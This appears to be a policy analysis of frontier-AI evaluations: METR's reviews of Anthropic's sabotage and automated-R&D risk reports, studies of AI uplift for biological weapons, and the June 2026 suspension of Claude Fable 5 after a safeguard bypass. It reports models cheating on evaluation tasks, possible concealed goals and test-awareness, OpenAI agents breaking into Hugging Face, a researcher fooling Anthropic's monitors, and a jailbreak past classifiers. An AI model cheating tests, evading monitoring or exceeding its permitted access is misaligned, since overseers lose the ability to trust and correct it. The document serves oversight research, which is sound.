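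None of these statements links a decision to either evaluation. Officials may have used the evaluations in private, but they gave other reasons for the public actions that followed. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder thought Kimi K3's weak cyber results fitted the accusation, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and a model trained on its outputs would therefore learn little about hacking. That explanation is a guess, which the institutes did not test. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation against Chinese developers generally. When the Commerce Department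 later tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware linked the change to a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales.

CAISI more clearly influenced a decision when it helped to get export controls lifted on an American model, Claude Fable 5. Neither government had an obvious way to stop the release of Kimi K3, and Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

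## METR's published disagreements with Anthropic's risk reports

METR and Anthropic have published their disagreements since October 2025, whereas readers of the Kimi K3 assessment could not tell whether the two institutes had ever disagreed. Anthropic writes a report arguing that a certain risk from its models is low. METR reads the unredacted version, asks for further evidence and writes a review, and both documents go online. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion in each of its first three reviews, but its objections to the argument grew more serious. In the third, METR found that Anthropic's report did not support the conclusion.

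The arrangement began as practice for a written case that Anthropic's rules for managing severe risks would require once a model passed a certain capability threshold. The case would be about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. No model had passed the threshold, but *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company wanted to find out early what problems would come up in writing and reviewing such a case. By February 2026 Anthropic had committed to producing this kind of report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but admitted that this was getting harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

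### The three reviews

The pilot report was mainly about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic concluded that the model posed a very low but not completely negligible risk of sabotage, which it defined as misaligned actions, taken without human direction, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that all nine were less likely because Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

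In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4 was very low and thought the evidence was good enough to show it. Its main doubt was about Anthropic's argument that a model with a secret goal would have to work out how to conceal it, which would be very hard to do without leaving traces in its written reasoning. METR replied that a model might not need to work this out. If training had penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, it could have learned not to write them down. It could also have learned to recognise tests without saying so, in which case its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR still considered serious sabotage unlikely because Opus 4 was not very capable.

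The importance of this objection depended on how much pressure training had put on the model's written reasoning, which only Anthropic could find out. METR had sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published an account of how it had dealt with the problem. An outsider could hardly have caught this by reading the public version. METR also wanted to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

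In February 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Opus 4.6 by a somewhat different argument. Two of its four general claims were now about the model's goals: that training was unlikely to have produced dangerous goals, and that an alignment assessment, a set of tests and audits meant to detect them, had found none. The other two were that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and that it had only a limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans. Anthropic no longer included unreliability at complex tasks among its general claims.

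In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic about the overall risk but marked itself "uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 could hide its goals. The test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not studied in depth how often the model noticed this or whether noticing changed its behaviour. The assessment had also missed some mild misbehaviour, so it might have missed worse. As one example of misbehaviour, METR reported 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic offered very little evidence of the upper limit of Opus 4.6's abilities. METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a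 major incident.

Anthropic revised the sabotage report while METR was reviewing it, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. For example, METR had asked Anthropic to explain which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably as claims that a test could disprove.

METR's third review, in May, covered the risk that AI could automate research and development (R&D) in fields such as weapons or AI itself, and so produce dangerous advances very quickly. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of this kind of catastrophe. Its models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software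 around it. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 believed it could.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why this result was such weak evidence. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would all have chosen it, even though a 40% risk is not very low. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had left it sceptical that people can judge such effects on their own work.

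Five of the 16 employees did not give the reassuring answer at first. Three said the model was likely to reach the threshold within three months, and two said it already had. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either misread the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give the reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, corrections could only make the result look safer. One of the five never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

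METR also found a flaw in Anthropic's reasoning that a better survey would not have fixed. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR argued that partial automation could also make progress dangerously fast. This could happen if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, even with humans still choosing the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI's abilities in AI research as an early warning of its abilities in every other field. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

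METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate and, on that evidence alone, would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of the model automating any risky field of science. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These were small edits, and METR still objected to the survey's design.

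### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with the argument

| | Pilot report, October 2025 | Opus 4.6 sabotage, March 2026 | Automated R&D, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conclusion | Risk very low, not negligible | Risk very low, not negligible | Risk very low |
| METR on the conclusion | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| METR on the argument | Supports the conclusion, with some flaws | Several claims weak without more analysis | Does not support the conclusion |
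| Role of evidence from after release | Small | Raised METR's confidence | Essential |

A joint statement that Anthropic and METR considered the risk very low would have been accurate all three times. But it would have left out the most useful thing a government could learn from the reviews: Anthropic's own evidence gave weaker support for that conclusion as its models improved.

The difference between a flawed argument and an inadequate one matters most before a model's release. If a government had had to decide in early February whether to allow Opus 4.6, with only Anthropic's reports and METR's comments on them, METR would have agreed with Anthropic about sabotage, though with less confidence. On automated research, METR says that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information, and would have treated some of its objections as critical if the answers did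 not reassure it. METR could have run its own tests before release, but evidence from months of public use would not yet have existed.

Public use is also much better evidence about whether Opus 4.6 can automate research than about its risk of sabotage. If it could automate a whole field of science, some of its many users would probably have noticed and said so. But a model that was good at hiding its goals might produce no incident at all in a few weeks of use.

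A weak argument for a true conclusion can also do harm later. Anthropic could run the same survey on its next model and get the same reassuring result, even if that model was unsafe. A government that had recorded only the agreement would have no reason to ask for a better method.

### How METR makes its disagreements readable

METR judges each of a report's main claims on whether the company has explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It also grades each issue it raises as minor, significant, or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue is serious enough to make METR disagree with the conclusion.

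The third review exposed a flaw in the grades. METR had no critical issues to report because it agreed with the conclusion, even though its agreement was based on evidence outside the report. The overall conclusion therefore gets the same marks in METR's final tables in March and in May: significant issues with the reasoning, sufficient information, and "agree". Only the text shows that METR found one argument weak in places and the other inadequate. METR could fix this by adding a column for whether the report's own evidence establishes the claim.

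METR also comments on the passages that Anthropic removes before publication. In its first two reviews it applied four tests:

- Scope: how much did the company remove, and what sort of material was it?
- Justification: does METR agree with the company's published reasons?
- Balance: has the company weighed its own interests reasonably against the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality: does any of the missing text bear on a point where METR and the company substantially disagree?

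In the *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive details without a comparable public benefit. METR found this reasonable overall, but advised Anthropic to summarise some redacted material on how much Opus 4 had improved on the previous model, because part of METR's own judgement depended on it. Anthropic added a partial summary. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR accepted all five redactions, though it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside.

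These tests apply only to text that a company has written and then removed, so a company can avoid them by leaving evidence out of the report from the start. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to examine, but it relied heavily on unpublished material, including the survey itself. METR says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

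METR tries to show where its opinions depend on evidence that readers can't see. In the March review, it labelled some objections as resolved by private correspondence. For instance, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was less inclined than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research. METR objected that the company had not explained why, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained it privately. Readers know that METR found the explanation convincing, but they can't judge it themselves.

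Private evidence sometimes gave METR new concerns. Anthropic told it about methodological problems in an experiment on how well Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed, and said the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

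For both 2026 reports, METR published one review of the text it first received and a second that took account of Anthropic's revisions. METR recommends that readers use the first review, both for the sabotage report (METR, 2026) and for the one on automated research (METR, 2026). The second reviews list the objections METR withdrew, so readers can see what Anthropic changed under criticism and whether the two parties agreed from the start or settled their differences later. In 2025 METR gave only the totals, which fell from six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier draft to three significant and nine minor in the published review.

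These differences appeared in print in 2025 partly because Anthropic decided not to wait for agreement. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with METR's review and with a second one by an internal Anthropic team, but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published because the subject was timely and agreement on difficult factual and conceptual questions might have taken a long time. By then the review had lasted more than two months. Waiting might have produced a better report, but it would also have given both sides a reason to settle on vaguer wording.

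### Vetoes, silent exits and redactions

Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews and to remove sensitive information from them. It used neither right on the May review, but in March it had METR reword one minor objection that revealed too much about training. Anthropic had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants Anthropic's control over future reviews to be limited to redactions.

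METR had already dropped the veto in another project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI, but they had no right to approve the report. METR also chose the question itself, whereas in its reviews it had worked through Anthropic's argument. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such a deployment hard to shut down.

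Part of the evidence came from a METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could cover a real model's written reasoning.

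The companies kept other control over the Frontier Risk Report. Any of them could leave without explanation until it had approved the use of its private information, so readers cannot know whether another company took part and then withdrew. A company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave. The companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore little help to a government that wants to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

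In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour, which led to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data or noted in their drafts that it was incomplete. They ended up with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, too many for three people to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

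METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigation covered events from 26 June to 13 July, so it left out earlier incidents during training and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. A regulator would need to know all three to decide whether OpenAI could safely resume such tests.

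OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. At the top of its report, METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This statement applies only the materiality test and does not give METR's opinion on whether each removal was justified. OpenAI also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

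OpenAI published its own account of the incident, informed in part by METR's work, but METR did not see it beforehand or check its claims. The public therefore got two descriptions of the same events without a statement of where they differed. Such statements are the main thing METR's reviews of Anthropic provide.

### Who the reviews are for

METR and Anthropic do not mention any government decision that relied on the three reviews. Officials may well have read them without leaving a public record. But Anthropic did not design the process for governments. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wants outside reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own employees.

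The policy also leaves Anthropic much choice about when to have a review. It requires one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent readers from judging the risk for themselves. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. The Trust had not used this power for the August 2026 risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after a series of cyber incidents, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed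 the risk reports for their transparency but noted that they still depended largely on what the company says about itself.

A government that wanted to act on METR's reviews would have received them late. METR sent Anthropic its finished reviews of the section on automated research on 27 April and published them in May, about three months after the release of Opus 4.6. METR warned readers that the reviews did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

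## Estimates of how much AI helps with biological weapons

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how well one set of evidence supported a conclusion, whereas evaluators of biological risk have mostly collected different sets of evidence. Their methods can give opposite impressions of the same generation of models. In 2025, the best models outscored specialists on written biology questions, but novices who used such models in a laboratory completed a demanding series of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

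### Questions, plans, laboratory work and forecasts

The cheapest method is a knowledge benchmark, a set of biology questions for the model to answer. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms. An evaluator can repeat such a test on every new model. However, nobody uses the model for a task during the test, so the score doesn't measure uplift.

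In a red-team planning study, participants play attackers and write a plan, with or without AI, and experts then grade it. In a laboratory trial, participants do physical work that resembles part of the harmful task. Evaluators can also ask specialists to forecast the result of such a trial, which is quick but depends on what the specialists already believe.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early study of attack planning by RAND, an American research organisation, using models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers worked on four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Three extra teams with different mixes of experience used a model too. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts scored each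 plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores with a geometric mean, so a plan scoring 9 and 1 would get 3 rather than 5.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans for a biological attack made with and without AI, and concluded that planning one was beyond the models' abilities. The comparison alone can't support a claim that strong, because only four teams worked without AI and the researchers thought that differences between teams probably mattered more than access to a model. They also didn't measure how far short the models fell, so their result gave no indication of how long it would hold.

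OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4 around the same time, from a study in which people worked alone to find key information. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their results, since finding information is only part of creating a biological threat. Critics also objected that OpenAI had applied a correction that changed which results counted as significant. Researchers who test many outcomes often use such a correction, which requires stronger evidence for each outcome, to avoid false alarms. It also makes them more likely to miss a real effect, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

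### A randomised trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

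The participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance: whether a participant completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

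The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

People with AI did better than those without it on most of the other measures. They were ahead on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5%, but excluding the other participants weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate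 steps the researchers tracked.

After the main analysis, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gave a ratio of 1.32. These estimates weren't part of the registered plan, so they deserve less weight than planned results.

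"No significant difference" is a fair summary of the main result, which is about finishing the whole sequence, because that result could easily have come about by chance if AI had no effect. "Some uplift is likely" is a fair summary for a typical task, because the probability of uplift is 85.5%, well above even odds but below the 95% that scientists usually ask for. A claim that AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory would go beyond the data.

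How to read the trial also depends a lot on whether the effect is expressed as a ratio or in percentage points. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The ratio between those figures, 2.25, lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial can't exclude it. But the gain of 15 percentage points lies outside the interval of about −10 to +7 points given by Newcombe's method, a standard calculation for the difference between two proportions. The forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 people with AI to succeed, and only four did. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports some confidence that there was no large effect, and these results are good grounds for that.

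That conclusion applies only to the participants and models in the trial. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so they didn't test whether anyone could run a whole project. Some participants may have used AI poorly, since 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. In a personal account published by METR (2026), a co-author of the trial says several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result. The co-author also warns that trials may underestimate how much AI can help people who have had longer to learn how to use it.

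### Why the published findings differ

Two RAND authors have since reached a much more alarming conclusion than their colleagues did in 2024. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) asked three models from 2024 how to produce a virus and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They also disputed the common view that such work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words. Their examples included a Norwegian ultranationalist who had carried out difficult chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

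Newer models account for only part of the change. Brent and McKelvey had no internet-only group, so their conversations show what a model can explain but not how much it adds to what people could find elsewhere. The laboratory trial gives mixed support to their argument about tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet-only novices learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be hard without a teacher, but about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks. For those with AI, bad advice may have contributed as much as lack of skill, because the models often made mistakes in the DNA task.

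RAND's researchers don't all share Brent and McKelvey's view. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could take the first steps in operating specialised biological tools, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Two months later, Steph Guerra, a co-author of that paper and lead author of another RAND report, said that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). Without a list of those thresholds, readers can't tell whether she disagrees with Brent and McKelvey. A minister who wanted RAND's view could find quite different answers in different RAND publications.

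UK AISI reported a larger effect than Hong and colleagues did, but for a different task. It asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol, a set of step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Their success rate rose by a smaller factor, which depends on how many people succeed with the internet alone. If 20% do, 4.7 times the odds means that 54% succeed with AI, or 2.7 times as many. If 50% do, it means 82%, or 1.6 times as many. Even so, the effect is probably larger than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which would make sense if AI helps more with writing instructions than with carrying them out.

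| Study | Models | Who used them | Measure | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Teams of researchers | Experts' scores for a written plan | No significant difference |
| Brent and McKelvey | 2024 | The authors | Accuracy of guidance | Models can guide a motivated user |
| UK AISI | Up to October 2025 | Non-experts | Feasible written protocol | 4.7 times the odds |
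| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Novices | Completed laboratory work | No significant difference |

UK AISI says that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much people used AI and whether they managed to grow cells, although their estimate was too uncertain to rule one out. This difference is harder to explain, and UK AISI has published only a summary of its laboratory results. UK AISI's participants may have had easier tasks, or the keenest participants may have used AI more and succeeded because they were keen.

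Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on safeguards before the trial's results came out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. It had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The novices in the trial used Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5, so the trial's null result covers some of the models released with these precautions.

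The companies and the trial team applied different standards of proof. Until 2025, a company could argue that a model was safe because it did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. That argument failed once OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, a figure METR cites. The companies then asked whether they could show that a model was below the threshold, while Hong and colleagues asked whether they could show that AI helped.

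Suppose a government sets its threshold at a ratio T. The evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold if the whole interval lies above T, and that it has not if the whole interval lies below T. If T falls within the interval, the evidence shows neither. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is therefore inconclusive if T is 1 or 2, but puts the model below the threshold if T is 3. The government is responsible for choosing T and deciding what to do when the evidence is inconclusive.

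More laboratory trials would narrow the interval, but they take too long to guide each release. This one took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and its results came out nine months after Anthropic's decision. Four new frontier models were released during the trial. Its co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks. He accepts that this depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards after release, so it wouldn't work for open-weight models.

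### What company reports leave out

Officials can trace differences like these only if evaluators describe how they tested. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, and assesses how well a report describes a test, whatever the quality of the test itself. Its 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives, fall into six groups:

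- Threat: what danger the test concerns, which results would rule it in or out, and an example question.
- Construction and marking: how many questions there are, what type they are, and who or what marks them.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the team tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the best performance.
- Performance: typical or maximum scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
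- Baseline: how people did on the same test and who they were, or another point of comparison.
- Interpretation: the conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement over what they mean.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped to write this standard, used it to assess the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked example questions, a full account of elicitation and a clear statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The last omission matters most to a government, because it makes a dangerous result easier to explain away. The reports came out before the standard did, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting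 was generally becoming more detailed.

Small omissions in a report can hide a real change in a model's ability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test built by SecureBio, but it had used an easier version of the test, with one correct answer per question. On the version SecureBio recommends, where the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

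Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

### Disagreement over evidence that is hazardous to publish

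Some of the details that companies would report under STREAM could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave these details out, show them to an independent party such as a state institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. This could assure readers that a company had tested its model properly, but officials still wouldn't learn why two evaluators disagreed, especially if the institute that signed the statement was one of them.

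A single government body with security clearance could examine all the hazardous evidence, so fewer people would need to see it. It could compare confidential results from several companies on one scale and combine them with intelligence about who might attempt an attack. Officials would also know whom to ask. But one mistaken assumption, for example about the importance of tacit knowledge, could affect every estimate without any outsider being able to notice. Such a body would have reassured ministers if it had adopted RAND's 2024 conclusion and alarmed them if it had adopted Brent and McKelvey's. Either way, ministers might never have learned that qualified people disagreed.

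Several teams with security clearances could read the same evidence and write their estimates before seeing one another's. Officials could then ask them to identify where their reasoning diverged, such as on whether a protocol would work or whether a novice could follow it. But every additional team increases the risk of a leak, and few people have both the biological expertise and the clearance. Teams chosen from such a small group and using the same secret tests might also make many of the same errors.

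The choice between separate evaluators and one advisory body matters less if evaluators keep secret only what they have to. They can reveal a model's date, who used it, the measure of success and the standard of proof without explaining how to make a weapon, and these facts explain most of the differences between the studies in the table. Hong and colleagues published their design and success rates after an advisory board that included national security experts approved it. A second security-cleared team could also regrade a sample of UK AISI's protocols and publish only how often the two teams agreed. Disagreements that rest on intelligence about attackers would have to stay secret, so officials would need to hear both teams in private.

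## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government order led the company to switch off the model for all users. Officials acted mainly on a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic accepted that the researchers had got the model to do something it was meant to refuse, but denied that this added any danger. As far as the public record shows, neither Amazon nor the government published its evidence, even after the controls ended on 30 June.

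Anthropic had released the model in two versions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations that defend computer networks because, according to Anthropic, the model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and anyone could use it. The most important safeguards are classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifiers failed completely, every Fable 5 customer would in effect have Mythos 5.

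### Tests before the launch

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced the release on 9 June, summarises the earlier tests. Most were searches for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. Outsiders whom Anthropic invited to look for one in a "bug bounty" found none in over 1,000 hours. An unnamed partner put single harmful requests to Fable 5, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none. UK AISI had only a brief period for testing but "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

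If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, a thousand hours without a success is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one discovery about every 330 hours. Attackers could put in far more time than that once the model was on sale. Anthropic acknowledged this in general terms, saying that it thought perfect protection was probably impossible and that it aimed to make any remaining methods slow and expensive to find.

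UK AISI's result was the least reassuring, and Anthropic gave it half a sentence in the launch post, without saying how close the institute had come to a universal jailbreak or how long it had worked. Three days later, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. That was consistent with the launch post but left out UK AISI's progress.

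The US government had also helped to test the safeguards, according to that statement. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. But several sources told Fox Business that the government had described the launch to Anthropic as the first test of the president's executive order of 2 June on AI and cybersecurity.

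### From Amazon's report to the order

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took his researchers' finding to senior officials on Thursday 11 June, reports Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and a large investor in it, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but Amazon would not discuss the matter. The White House had the National Security Agency (NSA) check the finding, and the agency concluded that someone could remove the model's guardrails, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

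Accounts differ on whether anyone else had found the same problem. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the five had found a workaround themselves. Six independent discoveries would have been much stronger evidence than one, but calls that only repeated Amazon's warning would have added almost nothing. Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

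Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan reports that Semafor could not find out what this suspicion was based on, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a threat to national security. They gave no further details, an Anthropic source told Axios. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

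Bloomberg saw the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed such controls.

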